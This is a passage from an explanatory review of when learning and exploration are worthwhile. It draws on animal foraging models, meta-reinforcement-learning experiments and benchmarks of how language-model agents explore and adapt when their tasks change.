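The weight *a* determines how much the latest patch counts. The learner inherits this weight and its starting threshold, and Eliassen and colleagues search for the best values of both. They measure the value of learning as the learner's average food intake minus that of the best fixed forager, using 2,000 simulated animals of each type.

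In the model, a learner loses food only through its behaviour, since there is no separate penalty for learning. Early in the season it samples more patches than it would if it already knew the habitat, and it spends time travelling between them when it could be eating. This is exploration in the strict sense, because the animal gives up food now for information that raises its intake later.

When the richness of the habitat stays constant, learning has no value. The inherited threshold is already right, so the learner spends effort acquiring knowledge that its genes could have supplied. Yet learning is most efficient in such a habitat, because estimates of its richness are accurate and stay accurate. Eliassen and colleagues conclude that the ease of learning is a poor predictor of whether it will evolve. The faster food supplies rise over the season, the more valuable learning becomes, and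 the more weight the best learners give to their latest patch.

The direction of the change matters as much as its speed. If food grows more plentiful during the season, the learner samples while food is scarce, when an hour of travel means missing little food, and uses the results in times of plenty. If food declines, the learner samples while food is plentiful and has less to gain from the results later, so the fixed threshold does better. The inherited threshold is wrong for part of the season in both habitats. This result is for the simple updating rule above, and a cleverer learner might still benefit from learning when food declines. But it shows that learning can fail to be worthwhile in a changing environment just because the learner has to sample when it has more food to lose.

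Learning is also less useful when finding food depends heavily on chance. Eliassen and colleagues give the example of an arctic fox that comes across a reindeer carcass in early spring. The fox can infer almost nothing from it about where the next carcass will be. A few months later, the same fox hunts eggs and chicks on a bird cliff, where it succeeds often enough to learn which parts are easier to hunt. In their model, the less regular the encounters with food, the more patches a learner has to sample. When encounters are highly irregular, even a forager that leaves every patch after the same length of time can do better than one that judges each patch by its yield, because those judgements are so often wrong.

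Real animals seem to make similar distinctions. Eliassen and colleagues cite observations of two related species of parasitic wasp. Both use a simple, unresponsive strategy when searching for evenly spread hosts. When the generalist species searches for clustered hosts, it adjusts its behaviour to its recent encounters, which then help it predict what is nearby.

The fixed forager in this model has an advantage that real animals may lack, because evolution has already given it the best threshold for a habitat that is the same every year. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, investigated whether learning would evolve even in a constant environment where the same choice is always best. Eliassen and colleagues conclude from this work that good inborn preferences may be hard to evolve, so they consider their own estimates of the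 value of learning conservative. If the right fixed behaviour takes many generations to evolve, learners can do well in the meantime, even in a stable environment.

### Training has the same two timescales

Meta-reinforcement learning repeats this arrangement in a computer. Its outer loop adjusts an agent over many lifetimes, as evolution does, and in its inner loop the agent learns within a single lifetime. In *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020) make this comparison and apply the biological argument to artificial agents. An environment that changes noticeably between generations, but slowly enough within one, favours learning, whereas a constant environment may favour innate behaviour. They suggest that researchers tune how fast the environment changes during training.

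They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which an animal follows innate instructions for switching between behaviours in response to what it sees. The lever with a lamp above it was an example. Variety in training therefore produces learners only if the agent can't tell the current task directly from its surroundings.

The RL² method, which did badly in Norman and Clune's bandits, is a common way to build such agents. It uses a recurrent neural network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next. At every step the network receives its own previous action and the reward that followed. Training changes the network's weights between lifetimes, but the weights stay fixed within a lifetime, so the agent can store what it learns about its current task only in the internal state. Nobody programs a learning rule into the network. If it tries an option, remembers the outcome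 and acts on it, training has produced that learning procedure because it earned more reward. Training can also produce a network whose internal state never affects its actions.

### How long a lifetime has to be for a trial to pay

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out which of these outcomes is best in a simple bandit and then checked which one training produces. The agent chooses between two arms on each of the T pulls in its lifetime. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm gives an average reward of μ, which is drawn once per lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Individual rewards from the risky arm vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l.

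The spread σ_p measures how much tasks differ from one another. The risky arm is bad in nearly every lifetime when σ_p is small, but its chances of being good or bad are closer to even when σ_p is large. The spread σ_l measures how hard each task is to learn, because the agent needs more pulls to estimate μ when payments are noisier.

The strategy they analyse is to try the risky arm n times, then commit to whichever arm looks better for the rest of the lifetime. The best number of trial pulls, n*, is the n that maximises

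−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)].

The first term is the expected loss from the trials, which is 1 per trial. The second is the expected reward from the remaining T − n pulls. The risky arm yields μ per pull on average, and the agent uses it only if its estimate μ̂ is above zero. The estimate combines the trial results with the agent's knowledge that the risky arm is usually bad, so a few lucky rewards from a very noisy arm won't raise it above zero. If no positive n gives a total above zero, the agent should always take the safe arm, and it will never learn what the risky arm yields.

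The formula is easiest to follow when payments have no noise (σ_l = 0), because one pull then reveals μ. The trial costs 1 on average. On each later pull, the agent earns μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, so

payoff of one trial = (T − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)] − 1.

For a normal distribution centred on −1 with spread σ_p, the expectation equals σ_p φ(1/σ_p) − Φ(−1/σ_p), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The following figures use this formula with three values of σ_p.

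| Spread between tasks (σ_p) | Chance that the risky arm is better | Average gain on each later pull | Shortest lifetime in which a trial pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 |

Halving the spread from 2 to 1 makes the required lifetime three and a half times as long, and halving it again makes it about seventeen times as long. As the spread shrinks, the risky arm is rarely better than the safe one, and its advantage is smaller when it is. An agent with 100 pulls should try the risky arm when the spread is 1 but not when it is 0.5. Tasks vary in both cases, so some variation between tasks isn't enough to make learning worthwhile.

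Noise can reverse the answer without any change in the variety of tasks. With a spread of 1 and a lifetime of 100 pulls, a trial without noise has a payoff of about 7. If payments vary around μ with a standard deviation of 3, no number of trial pulls has a positive payoff, since by the time the agent has a usable estimate it has spent too much to earn the money back. (An agent that could break off its trials after bad results would do a little better than one that fixes n in advance, so the formula slightly understates how often learning pays.)

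Fixed behaviour is best in two situations. In the first, tasks vary so little that the same response suits nearly all of them. In the second, tasks vary a good deal and an agent would benefit from knowing its task, but it can't learn fast enough to use what it finds out. Biologists have usually explained instincts by the first situation. Lange and Sprekeler argue that hard-wired behaviour should also include responses that take too long to learn. An observer couldn't tell which explanation applied just from seeing an agent repeat the same action in every task.

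### Whether trained networks find the boundary

Lange and Sprekeler then trained RL² agents on bandits with many combinations of σ_p and σ_l. Each agent was a small network with 48 recurrent units, trained for 30,000 lifetimes. It received the previous action, the previous reward and a signal of how much time had passed. The researchers measured exploration by counting how often the trained agents pulled the risky arm in test bandits where its mean was always −1, so each pull lost reward on average.

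The trained agents behaved much as the theory predicts. Over part of the range they tried the risky arm before settling on an arm, and over the rest they took the safe arm from the start. The boundary between the two regions was sharp. As predicted, longer lifetimes shifted it so that learning became worthwhile for harder tasks. The same training method taught some agents to explore and others not to, depending on the tasks and the length of the lifetime.

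The agents' networks also differed internally. In an agent that learned, the internal state moved to one of two regions depending on which arm was better. In an agent trained where learning wasn't worthwhile, the state always ended up in the same region, and the agent chose the safe arm even in lifetimes when the risky arm was better.

The boundary is sharp because the choice of how much to explore is close to all-or-nothing when payments are noisy. In the earlier case with a spread of 1 and noise of 3, lengthening the lifetime to 500 pulls makes learning worthwhile. About 13 trial pulls are best, with a payoff of about 4. But one trial pull has a payoff of about −1 and two have a payoff of −1.3, because so little evidence almost never changes the agent's choice, and the payoff becomes positive only at five. An agent that never explores would therefore earn less by exploring a little, although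 it would earn more by exploring a lot. As with the monopolist in Keller and Rady's model, the best behaviour jumps from one regime to another.

A jump of this kind is a problem for training, which improves an agent in small steps. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Each network had a lifetime of 100 pulls, and the task was close to the boundary, on the side where learning is the better strategy. Some networks explored, by widely varying amounts, while the rest never pulled the risky arm. When the task was moved away from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

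So training can settle on the wrong side of the boundary, which makes a single trained agent weak evidence about what an environment teaches. Averaging over agents can also mislead, because if some explore and others don't, the average may not match any of them. Settling on the wrong side loses little reward in this experiment, because the two strategies earn nearly the same close to the boundary. RL² lost far more reward by failing to explore in Norman and Clune's bandit tasks.

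Lange and Sprekeler mention a training choice that may affect when the two behaviours emerge. They gave the networks a bonus for acting randomly, which they gradually cut to a small fraction of its starting size, and they found this important for training to work. The agents all behaved randomly at first, and the two behaviours emerged only later. Because some of the bonus remained until the end, training always encouraged the networks to act randomly as well as to earn reward from the arms.

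### Longer lifetimes and more distant prizes

A bandit with one unknown arm leaves little room for different kinds of exploration. To see whether the pattern holds in a richer task, Lange and Sprekeler trained agents in a six-by-six maze with three rewards. The smallest was in the same place in every lifetime. The medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of eleven along the far edges. The rewards stayed in place for a lifetime, but the agent couldn't see them and could find one only by stepping on it. Each time it collected a reward, it went back to the starting corner.

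In Lange and Sprekeler's examples, agents trained with lifetimes of 10 steps learned to walk to the small reward repeatedly, which requires no learning within a lifetime. Agents with 20-step lifetimes searched the places where the middle reward might be, and agents with 50-step lifetimes searched for the large one. The set of possible mazes was the same in all three cases, so the differences in exploration came from how much time the agents had to use what they found.

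The agents that did search made good use of what they found. After finding the large reward once, they returned to it by a shorter route. Near the end of a lifetime, when there was too little time to reach it again, they went to the small reward nearby. This switch matches the calculation for the bandit, in which anything learned becomes less useful as fewer steps remain.

The agents learned behaviour suited to one length of life. When Lange and Sprekeler tested them with more or less time than they had trained with, reward per step fell as the mismatch grew. An agent trained on short lifetimes kept to its small reward even when it had plenty of time to look for something better. The researchers see this as a practical problem for robots. Engineers may train a robot with a short horizon so that it adapts quickly and avoids damage while learning, but a short horizon pushes training towards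 behaviour that explores too little to find the best policy, or that doesn't learn at all.

In all of these experiments, the task stays fixed while the agent acts. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that when it changes within a lifetime, the time over which the environment remains similar to itself plays the role that the length of the lifetime plays in their results. The bandit without noise bears them out. Give the agent an endless lifetime with no discounting, and suppose that before each new pull there is a probability q that the risky arm gets a new μ from the same distribution. Trying the arm then pays if

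(1/q − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)] > 1.

This is the earlier condition with T replaced by 1/q, the average time between changes. With a spread of 2, a trial is worthwhile if the arm changes less often than about once every 3.5 pulls. The threshold is once every 13 pulls for a spread of 1, and about once every 237 for a spread of 0.5.

Different kinds of environmental change can therefore push training in opposite directions. When tasks differ more from one another, agents need a shorter lifetime for learning to be worthwhile, so training is more likely to produce learners. But if each task lasts a shorter time, even an agent that lives forever may do best with fixed behaviour.

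## Do agents trained only for reward learn to explore when tasks vary?

Lange and Sprekeler's agents learned to explore when their lifetimes were long enough, but they also received a bonus for acting randomly during training. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, used no bonuses and varied how long each task lasted. They expected that an agent trained only to collect reward would explore under three conditions. The task has to recur so that what the agent learns early stays useful, the agent has to be able to remember what it learned, and training has to credit early actions with reward that arrives in later episodes. In their experiments, they removed these conditions one at a time.

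### Replacing the task more often

In these experiments, an agent repeats the same task for a run of episodes, which Rentschler and Roberts call a block. After each episode, a new task replaces the current one with probability 1/n, so a block lasts n episodes on average. At n = 30 the agent usually has plenty of time to use what it learns, while at n = 1 the task changes after every episode.

The agents faced two kinds of task. One was a bandit with three arms, each with its own probability of giving a reward. The other, Frozen Lake, was a grid with a goal and several holes, and the agent earned a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. The map stayed the same within a block, so an agent that had found the goal once could return to it by a shorter route.

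The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, with added weights that were adjusted in training. It took as input a sequence of past actions, observations and rewards, estimated how much reward each available action would bring over the rest of the block, and chose the action with the highest estimate. Reward in later episodes counted for less, and was usually multiplied by 0.9 for each episode ahead.

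The agent learned from records of random play during training, not from actions it chose itself. Random play keeps supplying trial pulls whatever the agent would have chosen. This may have helped the agent avoid giving up exploration too early, a problem for agents in Norman and Clune's bandits.

The table shows results on a scale where random choice gets 0 and an agent that already knows the task gets 1. For the bandit, it includes two standard methods, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. The ε-greedy method picks a random arm a fixed share of the time and otherwise picks the arm with the best record.

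| Mean episodes per task (n) | ε-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

At n = 30 the trained agent beat both standard methods without any instruction to explore. At n = 1 it did no better than chance in either task (the bandit score was 0.043, with a margin of error of 0.130). Faster replacement removed the benefit of exploring because the task was replaced before the agent could use what it had discovered.

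### What a falling score says about exploration

Rentschler and Roberts go further and conclude that agents stop exploring when tasks stop recurring. Their main evidence is the score, which measures exploration only indirectly. A short block also leaves the agent less time to use what it has learned, so the score would fall even if the agent explored as much as before.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. An agent that always spent the first three episodes of a block finding the best option, scoring 0 while it searched and 1 from then on, would have an average score of (1 − 1/n)³, the share of episodes that come after the search. That is 0.90 at n = 30, 0.73 at n = 10, 0.30 at n = 3 and 0 at n = 1. The agent's behaviour is the same in all four cases, but its scores fall about as steeply as the real ones.

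Real data from Thompson sampling support the same point. Its exploration rule does not depend on how long a task will last, yet its score falls from 0.614 to −0.066.

The gap between the trained agent and Thompson sampling is more informative. The trained agent leads by 0.09 at n = 30, 0.17 at n = 10 and 0.23 at n = 3. Thompson sampling keeps trying uncertain arms even when little time is left, so its deficit would be expected to grow if agents trained on shorter blocks had learned to settle on an arm sooner. However, the researchers filled the trained agent's memory with random play before each test, which may have affected the gap. The paper doesn't report how often agents tried uncertain arms at each value of n, which would show whether they had learned to settle sooner.

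Blocks also tie how long information stays useful to how long the agent lives. The agent's objective counts reward only until the end of the block, so a block works like a lifetime of random length. Lowering n shortens both, though it would be better to vary them separately. In the noiseless version of Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, the two changes had the same effect on whether a trial was worthwhile, so the distinction may matter little here. But an agent that lives through many changes could also learn to detect them, and this experiment doesn't reward that.

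Rentschler and Roberts found more direct evidence of exploration when they recorded where agents went over ten trials on one of the grids at n = 30. In the first three episodes, agents spent 85% of their steps on the starting square and the one next to it, and never reached the goal. They spread outwards over the next few episodes and were reaching the goal from the eighth episode on. Not every trial went this way. Some agents never found the goal, some found it early by luck and stopped looking, and the worst wasted many steps walking into walls.

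### Memory, and agents that don't look ahead

The results supported the second condition. In the bandit, the agent scored 0.704 with room for 1,024 tokens (the units of text a language model reads) and 0.547 with room for 64, but fell to chance with room for only 32. The grid needed much more memory because its episodes are longer, and an agent that forgets the map before it can use it is no better off than if the map had changed. The agent's score in the grid fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256, and to about 0 with 64.

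In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to 0, so that the agent's estimates covered only the current episode. An action then earned no credit for anything it revealed about later episodes. The agent still did about as well as before in the bandit, although they had expected exploration to disappear. In the grid, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still far above chance.

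They suggest this happens because the language model's estimates vary with the details of its context, much as if it were drawing a random guess from a range of plausible rewards. Acting on the highest guess would then resemble Thompson sampling, so they call the effect pseudo-Thompson sampling. In support, they found that the agent's choices were close to random at first and became more consistent as it gathered experience. They say the proposed mechanism still lacks a theoretical basis.

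There are simpler explanations. Suppose each arm's chance of giving a reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An untried arm then has an expected reward rate of 1/2, while an arm that has failed on its only trial has an expected rate of 1/3. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will therefore switch from the failed arm to an untried one, without choosing randomly or planning ahead. Before the agent has any evidence, all three arms have the same expected reward, so incidental details of the context could determine which one it picks. That would be enough to make its early choices look random.

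An agent gives up very little by trying a new arm in this bandit, because the arms all come from the same distribution. The two levers are a harder test, because an agent that maximizes only its next coin never pulls the uncertain lever. Norman and Clune's bandits, where RL² failed to explore, had the same feature. The grid falls somewhere in between, since an agent has to take many unrewarded steps to find a hidden goal. The grid is also where removing the long horizon made agents perform worse.

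So the zero-horizon agents sampled several options, but probably not to learn about them. This gives them some of the benefits of exploration when sampling sacrifices little reward, but we can't rely on them to explore when gaining information means giving up more.

### Getting ready for a change that comes on schedule

The tasks in those experiments changed at random moments. Some changes are regular enough for an agent to prepare for, and Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* that agents can learn to do so through training.

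Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network to produce an intrinsic reward, an additional signal that guides an agent's learning without being part of the task. Designers usually write such signals by hand, for example as a bonus for novelty. In every lifetime, a new agent started with a random policy and learned from the network's signal alone. An outer loop then adjusted the network so that later agents would collect more task reward over a whole lifetime. The network took the history of the lifetime as input, and it was the only thing carried over from one lifetime to the next.

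In the experiment with changing rewards, an agent could walk to one of three objects. Object A gave a reward of 1 or −1, object C gave the opposite of A, and object B always gave −0.5. A and C swapped rewards every 250 episodes of a 1,000-episode lifetime. Agents that learned from the trained signal recovered from a swap faster than agents that learned from the task reward itself. A few episodes before each swap, the signal also began to penalise the agent for going to the object that still gave the highest reward, and the agent's choices became less predictable.

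This helps because the agents learn by trying actions and repeating those that turn out well. An agent that is almost certain to choose A will rarely try C, so it will be slow to notice that C has improved. Making the agent less certain loses some reward before the swap and gains more afterwards. This is capability-seeking in the strict sense, and the capability is a readiness to learn.

This depends on the schedule, however. If the swaps came at random times, there would be no right moment to loosen the agent's habits, so it would have to stay somewhat flexible all the time. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how often the swaps came.

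The same method produced something like curiosity in a setting where tasks differed only between lifetimes. The agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The trained signal rewarded visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then rewarded going straight there. Two standard novelty bonuses also encouraged the agent to search, but they kept distracting it after it found the goal. Performance fell in several of their tasks when Zheng and colleagues trained the network on single-episode returns or hid the lifetime's history from it. These results support two of Rentschler and Roberts's conditions, a long horizon and a memory.

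An earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), describes an agent trained on two-armed bandits whose payoffs shifted during each episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The trained agent gave recent results more weight when payoffs changed quickly. Because one agent trained on all the speeds together, we can't tell from this experiment whether training only on fast change would have produced more exploration than training only on slow change.

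### Teaching a language model to use its first attempt

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents on large collections of different tasks. But ordinary training scores each attempt separately, so a model gets no reward for a failed attempt, even if that attempt would have helped it succeed the next time.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed what counts. Their method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting position, and stops when one succeeds. After a failure the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. The return credited to an action at step t of attempt n is

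G = g_t(n) + γ g(n + 1) + γ² g(n + 2) + …

Here g_t(n) is the reward from that step to the end of the current attempt, g(n + 1) is the reward of the whole next attempt, and γ sets the weight given to later attempts. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training on single attempts.

An invented example with two attempts shows the effect of γ. Suppose a cautious first attempt succeeds half the time and teaches the model nothing, so the second also succeeds half the time. An inquisitive first attempt succeeds only 40% of the time, but if it fails, the second succeeds 80% of the time. With γ = 0, the cautious approach is worth 0.5 and the inquisitive one 0.4. With γ = 0.6, LaMer's default, the cautious approach is worth 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 and the inquisitive one 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.69. The inquisitive approach is better when γ is above about 0.43.

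Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, both with LaMer and with ordinary reinforcement learning. To match the amount of data, they used eight groups of three linked attempts per task for LaMer and 24 separate attempts for ordinary training. The tasks came from Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), the game MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and its figures for ordinary training come from the strongest of four algorithms.

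| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer's advantage is about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11, 14 and 19 points, with the MineSweeper and Webshop figures swapped.) On the first attempt, LaMer is 8 points worse on MineSweeper and 6 points worse on Webshop. Both tasks hide information from the player, so one would expect this from a model that spends part of its first attempt gathering information. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, LaMer does no worse on the first attempt, and its later gains must come from correcting its plans.

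Both models trained on the same variety of tasks, so variety alone didn't cause the difference. The model whose training counted later attempts learned to use early attempts to help with them. It also did better on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. In simulated household chores, success rose from 58.1% to 81.0% on one unfamiliar kind of chore and from 36.0% to 50.2% on another.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the horizon (γ) and the memory. A γ of 0.6 gave the best results on Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper benefited from a higher value, such as 0.9. A model that could read only its own reflections did better than one that could also read a full record of its earlier attempts, by 6 points on MineSweeper. They did not vary how quickly tasks changed. Each task stayed the same for all three attempts, so the experiment shows how to teach exploration in a fixed task, but not how much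 the gains would shrink if the mines moved between attempts.

Training on varied tasks can also make a model explore less. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits, with a new bandit every 50 pulls. The trained models earned about as much reward as standard exploration methods and far more than they had before training. But they had become greedier, and were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Some were trained to imitate a standard method that favours rarely tried arms, and these earned more than the method itself, partly by dropping arms after a few disappointing results.

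Settling early may be a reasonable response to the training objective, because with only 50 pulls, a policy that does so can earn more on average even if it fails badly in a few runs. A rise in reward is therefore poor evidence of a rise in exploration, and Rentschler and Roberts's scores have the same weakness.

### Models that meet a hidden change at test time

Of the training experiments, only Rentschler and Roberts's compares different speeds of change across whole training runs. *Learning to reinforcement learn* and the work by Zheng and colleagues include training tasks that change within a lifetime. LaMer and the Qwen 2.5 bandit experiments train on tasks that differ between lifetimes but stay fixed within each one. The studies that follow do no training and introduce change, if at all, only when they test finished models. They can therefore measure how well a model copes with change,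 but not whether a changing environment would have taught it to explore.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt through the contents of their context while their weights stay fixed. They argue that a good average return doesn't show that an agent can adapt to change, because it might do well in the stable stretches and badly after each change. They recommend measuring how quickly agents recover after a change, and varying how often changes happen and how visible they are.

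*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) follows part of this advice. The benchmark gives an agent a role in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. The agent sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and picks one of four responses to each, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines the best response from some of the numbers, and the rest are distractions. At some point the rule changes without warning. A different number replaces one that mattered, and another that mattered now has the opposite effect.

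Before each batch of cases, the agent can run probes, which are test cases it makes up to see how well each response would do. After it answers a batch, only the scores stay visible, so it has to probe to learn the rule. The main score is 0 for random choice and 100 for always choosing the best response, with partial credit for good alternatives.

| Model | Score | Different probes per episode | Accuracy in identifying what changed (%) |
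|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

To see what held the models back, Wang, Lai and colleagues changed one feature of the benchmark at a time. When the rule stayed the same, scores rose by 6.2 points on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, at 14.7 points, while the weakest models gained less than a point because they hadn't learned the original rule either. When completed cases stayed in view, so that evidence built up without any probing, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. When forced to probe before every batch, the models made many more probes but scored 2.0 points lower.

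The models were therefore better at learning from evidence than at collecting it. More probing didn't help, which suggests that they chose uninformative probes, although the researchers didn't directly measure how informative the probes were. Evidence that a model doesn't have to collect can also mislead it when the environment changes. Qwen3.8 27B did worse when old cases stayed in view, apparently because it kept relying on them after the rule had changed and almost stopped checking.

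The six models that had learned something before the rule changed lost an average of 27 points of accuracy in the first batch after the change, and each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level at the end of the episode. The researchers also asked the models to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. In 36% of the episodes they could compare, the model gave the same description both times. Models noticed more easily when a new factor started to matter than when a familiar factor's effect reversed.

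This benchmark is lenient because probes don't reduce the agent's score. A model that explores too little under these conditions would presumably do no better if each probe lowered its reward. The 6.2 points also measure how much a change hurts performance, not how much it raises the value of exploring. The benchmark includes only one kind of change.

### Habits that outlast their usefulness

Part of the difficulty may be that language models settle into routines. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave models three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. The reliable group changed without notice during a 90-turn session but stayed the same in control runs.

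When the newly reliable group of tools had never worked before, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed its task in 66% of turns, compared with 94% in the control runs. GPT-5.5 did better, at 87% compared with 98%, because it called several groups in the same turn and so usually included one that worked. An agent that does this can keep completing tasks after a change it hasn't noticed, which makes sense when extra calls carry no penalty.

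Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that last worked and to switch after a failure. On a measure of how consistently a model used only the reliable group, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, while the two weaker models hardly improved. The stronger models evidently could track the change and needed only to be told to do so. An older paper, *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025), similarly reports that early GPT and Gemini models often committed to poor arms in a bandit, and did better when the instructions told them to find out which arm was best.

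Some of this rigidity would be harmless in a stable environment. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose repeatedly between two arms. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models still mostly chose one arm. At the least random setting, they chose the same arm at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models soon found the better arm and rarely tried the other again.

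The researchers see this as a failure to explore, but it barely reduced the models' rewards. When the arms are equally good, it makes no difference which one a player picks. When one arm was better, GPT-4.1 earned 73 rewards in 100 choices and Gemini 2.5 earned 74, while a player who knew which arm was better would expect 75. The same habit would lose many more rewards if the better arm could change, but the researchers left that test for later. They also limited the models to a one-character answer, with no room to reason, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave when they can think first.

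### When the surroundings change but the rules don't

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these studies on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules, which players have to discover over five or ten episodes. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Averaged over the games, the best score in a run was 80.1 out of 100 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra. *AdaExploreBench* included neither GPT-6 Astra nor any Claude model, and neither benchmark tested Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

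The best human players averaged 84.3, but this average counts only the top performer among the 21 to 30 students in each game, so it doesn't describe a typical person. How the top players played may be more informative. In games that repeated exactly, the three best humans varied their actions more between episodes than the models did. After an episode that went worse than the one before, they set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. In a game about making gems, one run of Claude Opus 5 failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it knew.

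Half of the games change their characters, objects or layout in every episode but keep the same underlying rules. On these games, Li and colleagues compared how fast seven models, not including GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, improved when the game changed and when the same version repeated. The average gain per episode was about 4.2 points when the version repeated and 2.8 when it changed. Claude Sonnet 5's gain fell from 4.9 to 2.2 and Claude Opus 5's only from 4.1 to 3.5, while Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the game changed.

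The models differed in whether they recognised which of their discoveries would still apply later. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Claude Opus 5 learned a rule from the early bosses and applied it to the new ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash explored more than Opus 5 because they missed what stayed the same between bosses. They started again with each new boss, testing preferences they could have predicted.

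## Does constant change make self-improvement pay?

Claude Opus 5's early discoveries helped it later because they still applied to later bosses. Likewise, practicing a skill is worthwhile for an agent only if the skill stays useful long enough to justify the effort.

### A skill as an investment

Suppose a skill earns an extra b per step, and after each step there is a probability d that it becomes obsolete. With a discount factor g, the expected total is

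value of the skill = b / (1 − g(1 − d)).

Obsolescence works like extra discounting, because the chance that a skill will soon be useless lowers the value of its future rewards. For example, an agent with g = 0.99 might choose between a specialised skill that earns 1 per step and a general one that earns 0.5.

| Skill | Value if nothing changes | Value in a changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised (b = 1) | 100 | 9.2 (d = 0.1) |
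| General (b = 0.5) | 50 | 25.1 (d = 0.01) |

Change lowers the value of both skills and reverses which one is worth more. If learning either one means giving up 20 in value, both are worthwhile in the stable world but only the general skill is worthwhile in the changing one. If it means giving up 30, the agent in the changing world should learn neither.

So far the agent learns a skill only once. Suppose instead that whenever the skill becomes obsolete, the agent can pay k to learn an up-to-date version. If it always does so,

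payoff = (b − gdk) / (1 − g) − k.

The last k is the cost of learning the skill the first time, and gdk spreads the cost of later relearning over the remaining steps. For the specialised skill with k = 5, the best policy gives these results:

| Chance of obsolescence per step (d) | Average relearnings per 100 steps | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 46 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 21 |
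| 0.2 | 0 (never learns the skill) | 0 |

As change speeds up, the agent practices its skill more but benefits less from it. When d passes about 0.19, it does best to stop practicing altogether. More frequent practice therefore doesn't mean that practice has become more worthwhile, and the same is true of exploration in Posen and Levinthal's simulation.

Change does make efficient learning more valuable. Cutting k from 5 to 4 adds 1 to the payoff in a stable world, but 10.9 when d is 0.1, because the agent saves every time it relearns. At d = 0.25, the cut adds nothing, because the skill isn't worth learning even when k is 4. Efficient learning also affects which skill is better. With the obsolescence rates in the first table, the specialised skill beats the general one again if relearning reduces the payoff by less than about 5.6 each time.

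### Agents that never settle

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes problems in which this kind of relearning never ends. Informally, a problem is continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning.

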